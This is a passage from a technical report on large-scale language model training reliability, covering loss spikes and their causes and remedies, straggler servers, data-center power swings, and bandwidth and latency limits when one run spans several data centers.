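Engineers are more likely to notice very large errors, because these often cause crashes or loss spikes. They can then return to an earlier checkpoint, but it must be from before the corruption began. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault with a visible effect in one step out of 10,000 could contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices. A run that restarts from one of these checkpoints keeps part of the damage.

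ByteDance's production runs provide the most reassuring evidence. After introducing AEGIS, which checks for corruption continuously, the company also occasionally repeated whole training tasks and investigated unexplained failures. It found only one more faulty GPU, which had made errors in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. Continuous checking therefore seems to catch most corruption, and it takes less than 1% of training time. For runs without it, a normal loss curve is much weaker evidence that the model is undamaged.

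## What causes loss spikes, and does scale make them worse?

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss. A faulty chip can cause one, but spikes also happen on healthy hardware when an update changes the weights too much or numbers inside the model grow too large. Larger models are generally harder to keep stable. There is little evidence that the number of accelerators itself affects spikes, though a bigger cluster can lead developers to choose settings that do.

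### Spikes that recover and spikes that don't

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, gives examples of both from the largest model's training. In one spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for one step and then returned to normal. In another, it climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still too high more than 400 steps later. Training restarted from about 2,500 steps earlier and passed the same point without a spike.

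To count spikes consistently across models, the K2-Horizon team calculated how far each step's loss was above its recent median:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the typical distance of recent losses from their median, and the constant makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations. The team counted a spike whenever z went above 5. In the first phase of the largest model's training, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer.

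Short spikes seem to do little harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike in two models of up to four billion parameters and finds essentially the same loss on held-out data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion parameters, also reports that spikes of a few steps have minimal effect, but that longer ones can push test scores close to random guessing.

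*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) studies what it calls time-bomb spikes, in which the loss looks healthy for most of the run, then rises and never recovers. These can be the most expensive failures because the developer has already used most of the compute by the time the loss rises.

### Attention scores that grow too large

A language model's attention calculation gives each pair of tokens a score:

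s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Here q_i is the query for token i, k_j is the key for token j, and d is the number of values in each. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention:

p_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σₙ e^(s_in)

If a token's scores for two earlier tokens are 2 and 1, the softmax assigns them 73% and 27% of the token's attention. If the weights that produce queries and keys both grow tenfold, the scores become 200 and 100, and the first token gets practically all the attention. The softmax is now saturated, meaning that small changes in the scores no longer affect the result. The gradient through it is almost zero, so training can hardly correct the scores if the attention is on the wrong token.

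In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that every run with attention scores above about 10,000 diverged. When they forced large scores on a model with ten million parameters, its loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or other hidden layers.

### Adam updates that are too large

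Most of the models discussed here use the optimizer Adam or a close relative for at least some of their weights. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, Adam updates each weight w from its gradient g as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

The first moment m is a running average of the gradient, and the second moment v is a running average of its square. The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps updates similar in size whether a weight's gradients are large or small.

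This works badly if v is out of date. Suppose a weight's gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger and stays there. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m catches up much faster than v, and after ten steps the update is about 6.5 times its usual size. With β₂ = 0.95, v catches up sooner, and the update is almost normal by then. This is why lowering β₂ often stops spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) identifies this rescaling by the second moment as a primary trigger. *COPUS* (2026) describes a similar problem when engineers increase the batch size and learning rate during a run, because v still reflects the old gradients for a few steps.

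Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, propose a different mechanism, based on Meta's training of models with 7 to 546 billion parameters. In very large models, the gradients of some early layers can become smaller than Adam's ε. If the gradient for a weight is steady at 10^(−9) and ε is 10^(−8), the update is only 9% of its usual size, so the layer almost stops changing. If an unusual batch then raises the gradient to 10^(−7), the update grows tenfold, to 91% of its usual size. Many weights in the layer make this jump together, which changes the model enough to produce even larger gradients on the next step.

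The 546-billion-parameter model had frequent spikes, the 65-billion model had moderate ones, and the two smaller models had none. In the larger models, but not the smaller ones, Molybog and colleagues found layers whose updates had the pattern their theory predicts. The evidence is suggestive, but the largest run also had the most layers and a batch size 32 times that of the smallest run, so these four runs can't show which difference mattered.

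A large update can also explain why the loss recovers after a spike. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, with learning rate η and curvature λ, plain gradient descent changes the distance x from the bottom to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is 2.5, each step overshoots to −1.5x, and the loss more than doubles. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-parameter model. Its loss rises tenfold within two steps, but the jumps move the parameters to a flatter part of the valley, where the same learning rate is stable. It is not yet known whether spikes in very large runs work this way.

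### Rounding errors in the final layer

The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can change them when the computer rounds.

The 16-bit format BF16 keeps only about two to three significant digits. If two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, their probabilities are 27% and 73%. If both logits rise by 1,000, BF16 stores both as 1,000, because near 1,000 it can represent only every fourth whole number. The model then gives both tokens a probability of 50%.

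Chen and colleagues found that Adam makes the logits drift in this way during long runs. They trained 28-million-parameter models on about 28 times the usual amount of data for their size, with an unusually high learning rate. Runs that stored and computed the last layer entirely in BF16 failed first. Runs that kept a more precise copy of the weights failed later, and runs that used 32-bit numbers for this layer stayed stable with all five random seeds. Rounding errors grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

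This is strong evidence for these small models, because the precision of one layer determined whether they failed. Chen and colleagues caution that spikes in larger models at normal learning rates may be different. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its model's spikes to rounding or to a few extreme values inside the network. It also reports noticeably more spikes when the model calculated token positions in BF16 early in training.

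### PaLM, OPT-175B and "bad data"

The best-known early case of loss spikes is Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. *COPUS* counts roughly 20 spikes, while Molybog and colleagues say there were dozens. Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return.

The skipped text could cause a spike only in combination with particular weights and optimizer state. When the engineers later trained on the same batches from a different state of the model, they saw no spikes.

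More recent evidence supports this. Near step 199,538 of the K2-Horizon run, five of six attempts spiked at almost the same place after restarting from a recent checkpoint. After the engineers went back a further 3,500 steps, the run passed that point normally. Soon afterward, it got stuck again and resumed from one checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to an earlier one let it continue. Chen and colleagues also skipped the batches that triggered spikes in their small models, but this only postponed the next spike.

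Bad data does cause some loss spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes two early spikes to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated across an entire training sequence. Engineers can remove such text before training, but this won't fix an optimizer that is already close to instability.

PaLM's remedy takes fairly little time. On 100,000 GPUs with 20-second steps, going back 100 steps and restarting would take about 43 minutes, so 20 spikes would take 14 hours. That is about 1% of a two-month run, and far less time than a synchronous run of that size loses to hardware failures.

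Meta had more trouble with OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 GPUs, and it published a logbook of the run. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also reduced the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training. They briefly replaced Adam with a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress stalled. They had already left out some sources of text that seemed to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

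*BLOOM* (2022) describes a 176-billion-parameter model, almost the same size, that had only one loss spike and quickly recovered. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine how unstable a run will be.

### Reproducing large-model instability in small models

Researchers can rarely afford to repeat a giant run with different settings. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two known large-model problems, growing attention scores and drifting logits, in small models by raising the learning rate. They tested peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The fixes developers had used for large models also worked in the small ones.

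Without a fix for growing attention scores, larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones. Even with the fix, the final loss of larger models was more sensitive to the learning rate, and adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than making layers wider did.

The team also measured the largest attention scores in small models, fitted a curve to them and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged. A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation after the event, but the experiments concerned slow divergence, not the fast spikes that PaLM had. A model 1,000 times larger could also have problems that these experiments would miss.

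### What the remedies cost

**Query-key normalization** rescales each query and key to a standard length before comparing them. If each has 128 values, a score can't exceed √128, or about 11, unless the model learns to scale it back up. The method adds a small calculation to every attention layer. It let Wortsman and colleagues train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

**MuonClip** allows attention scores to grow until they pass a limit. It extends Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole instead of treating every weight separately. Muon learns more from each token than Adam but can make attention scores explode. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, when the largest score S in an attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) exceeds a limit τ, MuonClip multiplies that head's query and key weights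 by

√(τ / S)

If S is 400 and τ is 100, this halves both sets of weights and reduces the score to 100. The Chinese-language guide *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025) reports that 12.7% of heads needed this rescaling at least once in the first 70,000 steps of training Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After that, all scores stayed below the limit, so the method no longer changed any weights.

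**Z-loss** discourages logits from drifting by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ(log Z)², where Z = Σ e^(logit)

With the usual λ of 0.0001, the penalty is negligible when log Z is near zero but reaches 1.0 if every logit drifts up by 100. Chen and colleagues found that z-loss kept rounding errors under control with little overhead. Using 32-bit numbers for the last layer also worked, but 32-bit arithmetic is much slower and the logits need twice the memory. Their own remedy replaces Adam with a simpler optimizer in that layer only, which saves some memory.

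**Gradient clipping** limits the total size of the gradient. If its norm ‖g‖ is above a limit c, the software multiplies the gradient by c/‖g‖. This takes little compute, but a low limit also shrinks useful large updates. In the largest K2-Horizon run, clipping applied to 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, and did not prevent the spikes.

**Clamping** limits extreme values inside the network. The InfiX-V1 team introduced it only after seeing obvious spikes, and set the limit at 16. In the clamped layers, 99% of values were below 10, so the limit affected only outliers.

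When engineers apply several remedies together, they may not learn which one worked. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the first runs of a large mixture-of-experts model, in which training started normally but the model gradually stopped using its experts evenly. The loss and test scores stopped improving. From the loss curve alone, someone could have mistaken this for a model that had learned all it could. A few targeted changes failed, so the engineers, short of time, made six more at once. One was z-loss, but a bug set its weight to zero, so it can't have helped.

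### Have developers solved the problem?

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports "zero loss spike" while training a one-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and its published loss curve is unsmoothed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) makes the weaker claim that its 671-billion-parameter model had no irrecoverable spikes and needed no rollbacks, so there may have been spikes that recovered.

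DeepSeek's next models were less stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes "notable instability challenges" in training two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The engineers linked the spikes to extreme values in the experts, and the system for choosing experts seemed to make those values worse.

DeepSeek clamped the extreme values and used slightly older weights to choose experts than it used for the rest of the calculation. The second method slows training by about 20% while active, so the software turns it on only after a spike and turns it off later. DeepSeek says the overall slowdown was negligible and neither method harmed the model, but it doesn't have a complete theory of why they work.

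Other teams have had very stable runs in 2026. The InfiX-V1 team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint or lower the learning rate, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike in its run. But these reports cover finished models, so they probably make large-scale training look more reliable than it is.

*K2-Horizon* provides the most useful comparison because its team counted spikes the same way for every size. In the table, a rollback means going back more than 250 steps. The team later discarded some stretches of training, and the same problem can be counted more than once if the team repeated the steps where it occurred.

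| Model | Spikes kept in final run | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

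The largest model was the least stable, but instability did not rise steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model needed three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion-parameter model, even though both trained on the same batches in the same order. The 375-billion-parameter model's instability fell by two-thirds between phases, though its size and peak learning rate stayed the same. Its engineers had changed the data mix and reset the optimizer state, and either change could have helped.

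Spikes also occurred throughout most of these runs, whereas in the team's previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), they were concentrated early in training. The K2-Horizon team suspects the difference arose because it kept the learning rate at its peak, while K2-V2's fell gradually. The 0.9-billion-parameter model, the only one in the new family with a falling rate, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training.

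### Does the number of accelerators matter?

The total gradient for a given batch should be the same, apart from rounding, whether engineers divide the batch among 1,000 accelerators or 100,000. A larger cluster has more chips that could be faulty, but adding healthy chips doesn't make the model itself less stable.

Rounding could still matter, because a ring all-reduce that uses low-precision numbers rounds the sum more times when there are more replicas. DeepSeek-V4's engineers avoided this repeated rounding for the experts' gradients by having each accelerator collect all the contributions, sent in BF16, and add them in 32-bit precision. The K2-Horizon team also combined gradients in 32-bit precision.

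Batch size is a more likely link between cluster size and loss spikes. DeepSeek-V4's largest batch was 94.4 million tokens, which would give 100,000 accelerators an average of only 944 tokens each per step. Developers with huge clusters therefore have a reason to use larger batches, which keep the chips busier.

The evidence on whether large batches cause spikes is mixed. Molybog and colleagues argue that large batches do cause them, by making successive gradients more alike. But Wortsman and colleagues found little difference when they quadrupled the batch size, and Chen and colleagues saw time-bomb spikes sooner with smaller batches. InfiX-V1's batch size reached about 100 million tokens without any rollbacks. The experiments with small models used batches hundreds of times smaller than InfiX-V1's, so they may be weak evidence about giant runs.

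None of these studies trained the same model with the same batches and precision on different numbers of accelerators, which would directly test whether the number of accelerators affects loss spikes. There is stronger evidence that model size, depth, learning rate and precision affect spikes, so a developer who sees them after moving to a bigger cluster should first check what else changed.

### When caution makes the model worse

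A developer can avoid most spikes by lowering the learning rate, but the model may then learn too slowly. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss jumped during training and did not recover. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps but led to a higher final loss. The team instead rearranged the model's normalization and lowered β₂, which also stopped the jumps.

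In the earlier scaling example, a loss 0.01 too high was equivalent to wasting a tenth of the compute, while 20 PaLM-style rollbacks would waste only about 1%. Accepting some spikes can therefore be better than training with a learning rate that is slightly too low.

Filtering out difficult text has a similar drawback, because models often have the most to learn from tokens they predict badly. Chen and colleagues suppressed visible spikes by ignoring only the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss, but their models then learned less well.

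Updates can also become too small for reasons other than a low learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models grow, until Adam's usual ε of 10^(−8) is large enough to reduce the updates. Lowering ε to 10^(−15) improved the loss of their 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate. A developer who keeps ε at 10^(−8) in a much larger model could get a disappointing result even if the run has no loss spikes.

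## How do slow machines and power swings hold a run back?

In a synchronous run, every step takes as long as the slowest machine. A server that still works but runs slowly, called a straggler, can therefore hold back 100,000 GPUs without interrupting the run. GPUs use far less power while they wait. When tens of thousands of them go idle and restart together, a data center's demand can swing by tens of megawatts, which can damage the equipment that supplies its power.

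Goodput usually doesn't reflect the time lost to stragglers, because a slow step still makes lasting progress. The lost time lowers MFU instead, and is easy to mistake for the effect of inefficient code.

### Why rare delays become common

Suppose a run uses n servers, and each has an independent probability p of being slow in a given step. The step is on time only if every server is, so

probability of a slow step = 1 − (1 − p)^n

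If each server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being slow on a given step, about 19% of steps are slow with the 2,048 servers used in the Llama 3 run. With the 12,288 servers in Meta's 98,000-GPU test, 71% are slow. If a slow step takes twice as long as a normal one, the average step time rises by the same percentages. To keep slow steps to about 1% on the larger cluster, each server's chance of being slow would have to be about one in a million.

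Some servers are slow all the time. If one takes 10% longer on every step, so does the whole run. Meta's fault-tolerant system would not remove such a server, because it treats a GPU as failed only after 60 seconds. A replica that finishes a 20-second step five seconds late stays in the run, and the others wait for it.

### What slows a machine down

*Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon engineers, focuses on hardware and server settings. It describes "grey nodes", servers that pass the usual health checks but run slowly. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) finds that an uneven division of the work more often caused slowdowns at ByteDance. The table shows what each group measured in particular jobs or tests.

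| Cause | Company | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated GPU | Amazon | Clock speed 28% lower at 77°C than at 50°C |
| Failed network card | Amazon | Steps took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4 |
| Poor CPU settings | Amazon | Training up to 15% slower |
| Uneven pipeline stages | ByteDance | 9.9% faster after rebalancing |
| Uneven text lengths | ByteDance | 23.9% faster after rebalancing |
| Software pauses at different times | ByteDance | 12.6% faster with simultaneous pauses |

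A GPU lowers its clock speed to avoid overheating, so dust or a weak fan can turn a healthy chip into a straggler. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds.

When a network card fails, Nvidia's communication library can send that GPU's data through another GPU's card, which then carries twice the traffic. The run continues without setting off an alarm. Aging memory can also slow a server while correcting its own errors. Liu and colleagues found that some servers drew 10% to 15% less power than average and did less arithmetic, even though their utilization and clock speeds looked normal.

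Pipeline stages are hard to balance because the last one also has to calculate the logits and the loss. In a ByteDance test with four stages of nine layers each, calculating the logits took more than nine times as long as a normal layer. Engineers can give the last stage fewer layers, as Meta did for Llama 3, but they can only move whole layers. Even after tuning, the last stage of ByteDance's test model took 1.55 times as long as the others in the forward pass.

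Attention computation grows with the square of a document's length, so one document of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much as 32 documents of 1,000 tokens each. GPUs given the same number of tokens can therefore finish at very different times.

The software pauses come from Python, the language of most training programs, which occasionally stops to free unused memory. Each pause can last hundreds of milliseconds. If 1,000 processes each pause once every 500 steps, 86% of steps contain at least one pause when the timing is random, but only 0.2% do when all the processes pause together. ByteDance's engineers built a way to schedule the pauses, but a job can run out of memory if the pauses are too far apart. The right interval differs between jobs, and few teams have adopted the method.

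### ByteDance's study of 3,079 jobs

Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 pre-training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They recorded when each operation started and ended in a sample of steps. Then they replaced the unusual durations with typical ones and simulated how long the job would have taken. In a small test with one GPU deliberately slowed, the simulation estimated that training took 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98 times as long as normal, compared with measured figures of 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03.

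Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. By comparison, Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3% to 5% of its time, partly to interruptions. The two companies' figures cover different kinds of jobs, but they suggest that slow steps can waste at least as much computing time as breakdowns.

Faulty machines were rarely the main cause of slowdowns. The slowest 3% of workers (GPUs with the processes that control them) accounted for more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of straggling jobs. The last pipeline stage did so in 39.3% of them, and uneven text lengths affected 21.4%. But the few jobs with bad machines took 3.04 times as long as they should have, compared with an average of 1.28 times.

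Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown. This seems to contradict the formula above, but the formula assumes random delays, and most of the slowdowns in the study were about the same from step to step. A badly divided model, for example, is slow on any number of GPUs. ByteDance's engineers also watched the largest jobs more closely, and the jobs with long texts suffered more from stragglers but tended to be small.

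The study probably understates how much hardware matters in a giant run. Only 3.6% of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, and ByteDance had already screened its servers for faults. The researchers also had to leave out many jobs, including any that restarted more than 15 times, so the final sample covers 56.4% of GPU-hours. Some of the excluded jobs may have had bad machines.

Other studies have found larger losses. Lablup cites FALCON, a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, with an average delay of about 35%. The study covered only 27 jobs of this size, as Lin and colleagues point out, and those jobs ran on a shared cluster where jobs could compete for resources.

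Amazon's system cut the average training step from 17 seconds to 10 on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Better testing and monitoring raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from a very low 10% to 17%. Llama 3's training run reached 38% to 43%, so a well-run cluster would probably gain much less.

### Finding the machine that everyone is waiting for

The total step time shows that a run has slowed but not which machine is responsible, because all the machines finish late. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating such faults, cites production data in which finding a faulty machine by hand took more than 30 minutes on average and sometimes days.

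Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, it traces the chain of waiting in two stages, using diagrams called wait-for graphs:

1. **Finding the blocked operation.** The first graph shows the operations in which groups of GPUs exchange data. An all-reduce might be waiting for a transfer between pipeline stages, which is waiting for an exchange inside one layer. The tool follows this chain to its end.
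2. **Finding the GPU.** The second graph shows the GPUs in that operation. If seven have joined and are waiting for an eighth that never did, the eighth is the suspect.

Meta tested the tool on failures it had caused deliberately, all of them hangs. In 2.2% of them, the tool did not single out the right server but did include it on a short list of candidates. In most of these cases, the tool could not determine whether the sender or the receiver was at fault.

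For a job that is slow but still running, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in these exchanges. The GPU causing the slowdown usually has the lowest total, because the others wait for it. If an exchange takes half a second and seven GPUs arrive two seconds before the eighth, the tool counts 2.5 seconds for each of the seven and 0.5 seconds for the eighth.

Salpekar and colleagues do not report how accurate this second method is. The method also can't show why a GPU was late. For example, the last pipeline stage of a badly divided model would arrive late even on good hardware.

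Tencent built a system that can show which calculation slowed down. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs in which slowdowns wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of its compute. The system records each GPU's calculations continuously and compresses the records from 10 megabytes per step to 2.7 kilobytes. It slows training by less than 2%, while other detailed tools can slow it by 5% to 30%. In a job like that one, engineers would need to use it to recover about 30% of the lost time to offset the slowdown it causes.

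A server flagged as slow may be healthy, so a flag alone isn't enough to decide whether to remove it. Amazon's system wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy samples and missed 7.8% of slow ones. If these rates held for a cluster of 12,288 servers, 1% of them slow, the system would flag about 113 slow servers and 1,500 healthy ones. The real number of false alarms could be much lower if the healthy samples came from servers that were already under suspicion. Amazon limits the harm from false alarms by starting with mild, reversible repairs.

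Restarting also takes time. Amazon waits for the next checkpoint if a server slows the run by about 10%, and restarts at once if the slowdown is 20% or more. On 100,000 GPUs, it may be better to wait even at a 20% slowdown. If the next failure is half an hour away on average, steps that take 20% longer would waste about five minutes by then, which is less than a ten-minute restart would. Engineers could then replace the slow server during the restart that the failure requires anyway.

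### Why power demand swings

A GPU uses close to its maximum power while it calculates and much less while it waits for data. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power use can fall by 80% almost instantly, and estimates that 50,000 GPUs could drop from 35 megawatts to 7 when they stop calculating to communicate. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would drop by 56 megawatts, from 70 to 14.

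Power draw swings in every training step, and it can swing more when the whole run stops for a checkpoint or a failure. Meta's engineers saw swings of tens of megawatts around the time of Llama 3 and described them as "stretching the limits of the power grid".

The grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Jensen and colleagues say a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need about three to six minutes to follow a 56-megawatt change. If demand changes much faster than generators can respond, the grid's voltage and frequency can move outside their safe ranges.

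Regular power swings can be dangerous even if each one is fairly small. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies, and repeated changes at those frequencies can build up, like pushes on a playground swing. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, analyzes the power use of a large training job, in which most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can oscillate at less than one cycle per second, and neighboring generators at about 1 to 2.5.

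According to Choukse and colleagues, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations in January 2019. Its output swung by about 200 megawatts, and the oscillations stopped only when the plant went offline. Choukse and colleagues say the event caused no serious disruptions, but Jensen and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. The event shows that a regular disturbance can spread a long way, and a large enough training cluster could produce one of similar size.

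Power swings also wear out the data centers' own equipment. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that operators have sometimes had to replace batteries within months or weeks. One unnamed source said that gas turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and that the site had batteries to reduce the strain. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to the reporter.

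Another unnamed source, who works on data center financing, said some sites were running only about 80% of the time. Malik does not say how much of that downtime came from power swings. Several of the people quoted by name have a reason to stress the problem, because they sell equipment that would help solve it. But the basic concern doesn't depend on them, since Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all described large swings in their own training.

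### How smoothing works, and what it costs

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth demand:

| Method | How it works | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy work | Software gives GPUs useless calculations when real work drops off | Wastes energy and slows training by up to 5% |
| GPU power floor | The GPU keeps its power above a set level and limits how fast it changes | Used 10.5% more energy in a simulation |
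| Rack batteries | Batteries charge when demand drops and discharge when it rises | Cost and space |

Dummy work can also make a run less reliable. Microsoft's version, Firefly, shares each GPU with the training program, and a crash in one can spread to the other.

The power floor, a feature of Nvidia's GB200 chips, cannot remove the swings completely. Its highest setting is 90% of a GPU's rated power, and short peaks can reach at least 110%. A 100-megawatt job could therefore swing by 20 megawatts, which would be too much for a utility that allowed only 10.

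Batteries waste much less energy. Choukse and colleagues favor putting them in the racks, where they also protect the data center's own power equipment. But a run with 20-second steps could charge and discharge them more than 4,000 times a day, which helps explain why some wear out quickly. *EasyRider* uses electrical filters for the fastest changes and a battery for slower ones, and its software avoids draining the battery deeply. Its prototype spread sudden changes in power over tens of seconds, but it handled only 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can use more than 100 kilowatts.

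Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack batteries with smoothing on the GPUs. They argue that batteries large enough to cover a full start or stop may not be worth the cost, because those events are rare. But a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs with a failure every half hour would stop and start about 48 times a day, so larger batteries might be worth buying for it.

Smoothing can also delay recovery, as it did by 45 seconds in Meta's 98,000-GPU test. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain why, but a limit on how quickly power could rise again would have this effect. Without Meta's later fix, a 45-second stall every half hour would waste 2.5% of the run.

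## What changes when one run spans several data centers?

A training run that spans several data centers has to send data over longer links, which have less capacity per GPU and higher latency. This slows training only slightly when the buildings are close together, and Meta has trained models across neighboring buildings since Llama 4. When the data centers are in distant regions, developers need either very fast dedicated fiber or a training method that exchanges data much less often.

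### Why runs outgrow one building

Developers usually split a run across data centers because of power. If 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, a million draw 700 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, which is nearly as much as San Diego. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 in a single building but used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. They expect the next models to need millions of GPUs. The distances between sites will depend on where Meta can get power, grid connections and cooling, and some regions may be more than 200 kilometers apart.

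Meta plans a five-gigawatt cluster in Louisiana, Hyperion, a single site that would take about three hours to walk across (Fierce Network, *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, 2025). *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on networks that join clusters in different regions.

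### Meta's network between buildings

Meta divides each building into zones, which are groups of racks that share a layer of switches. Salpekar and colleagues report that a message to a GPU in another rack of the same zone takes 7 times as long as a message within a rack. A message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Each step outward adds switches and longer cables. In Meta's runs on 100,000 GPUs, 99% of packets arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings.

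The GPUs also have to share the links between buildings. In the cluster that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the GPUs can together send 2.8 times as much data as these links can carry. Li and colleagues give a range of 3 to 8 times for buildings in the same region, and expect a higher ratio between regions. At a ratio of 2.8, if each GPU has a 400-gigabit network card and all of them send data between buildings at once, each gets about 143 gigabits a second.

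### How much data has to cross

Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters and each gradient value takes two bytes. A full set of gradients is then 2 terabytes. In a ring all-reduce over N replicas, each replica sends

2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradients

With 12 replicas, that is 2 × 11/12 × 2 terabytes, or about 3.7 terabytes per replica in every step. If the exchange is to finish within a 20-second step, each replica needs

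3.7 terabytes × 8 bits / 20 seconds ≈ 1.5 terabits a second

in each direction. The real requirement is somewhat higher, because the exchange can't start until the backward pass has produced some gradients. If the backward pass takes two-thirds of the step, the figure rises to 2.2 terabits.

The table shows how long the same 3.7 terabytes would take on different links.

| Link | Capacity | Time to send 3.7 terabytes |
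|---|---|---|
| One 8,192-GPU replica's share between Meta's buildings | about 1,200 terabits a second | 0.03 seconds |
| WhiteFiber's link between two data centers | 136 terabits a second | 0.2 seconds |
| Minimum for the example | 1.5 terabits a second | 20 seconds |
| Fastest links in Google's test across US regions | 5 gigabits a second | 1.6 hours |

The first row assumes 400-gigabit cards running at full speed, which a real network won't quite reach. Neighboring buildings still have far more capacity between them than this exchange needs, but an ordinary connection between regions would need hundreds of times more capacity to handle it.

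### Why more bandwidth doesn't remove the delay

Engineers can increase bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, by laying or leasing more fiber. They can't do much about delay, because light in fiber travels at about 208,000 kilometers a second. Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* gives a delay of about 5 milliseconds for 1,000 kilometers, or 10 for a round trip. Real connections can be slower. Nvidia measured 21 milliseconds for a round trip between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. The extra delay probably comes from cables that don't follow a straight line and from equipment along the way.

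A few milliseconds of delay matter little if the exchange between replicas takes few passes. A ring of 12 replicas needs 22 passes. Even if every pass waited 10.5 milliseconds for a long link, the total delay would be 0.23 seconds, or about 1% of a 20-second step.

Delay slows larger rings much more. Li and colleagues simulated a run in which each ring had 1,024 GPUs and each step needed 62 exchanges of weights or gradients. Each exchange takes 1,023 passes, and each pass carries so little data that delay takes up most of the time. Training slowed sharply when the links between buildings had a delay of one millisecond, about what 200 kilometers of fiber adds.

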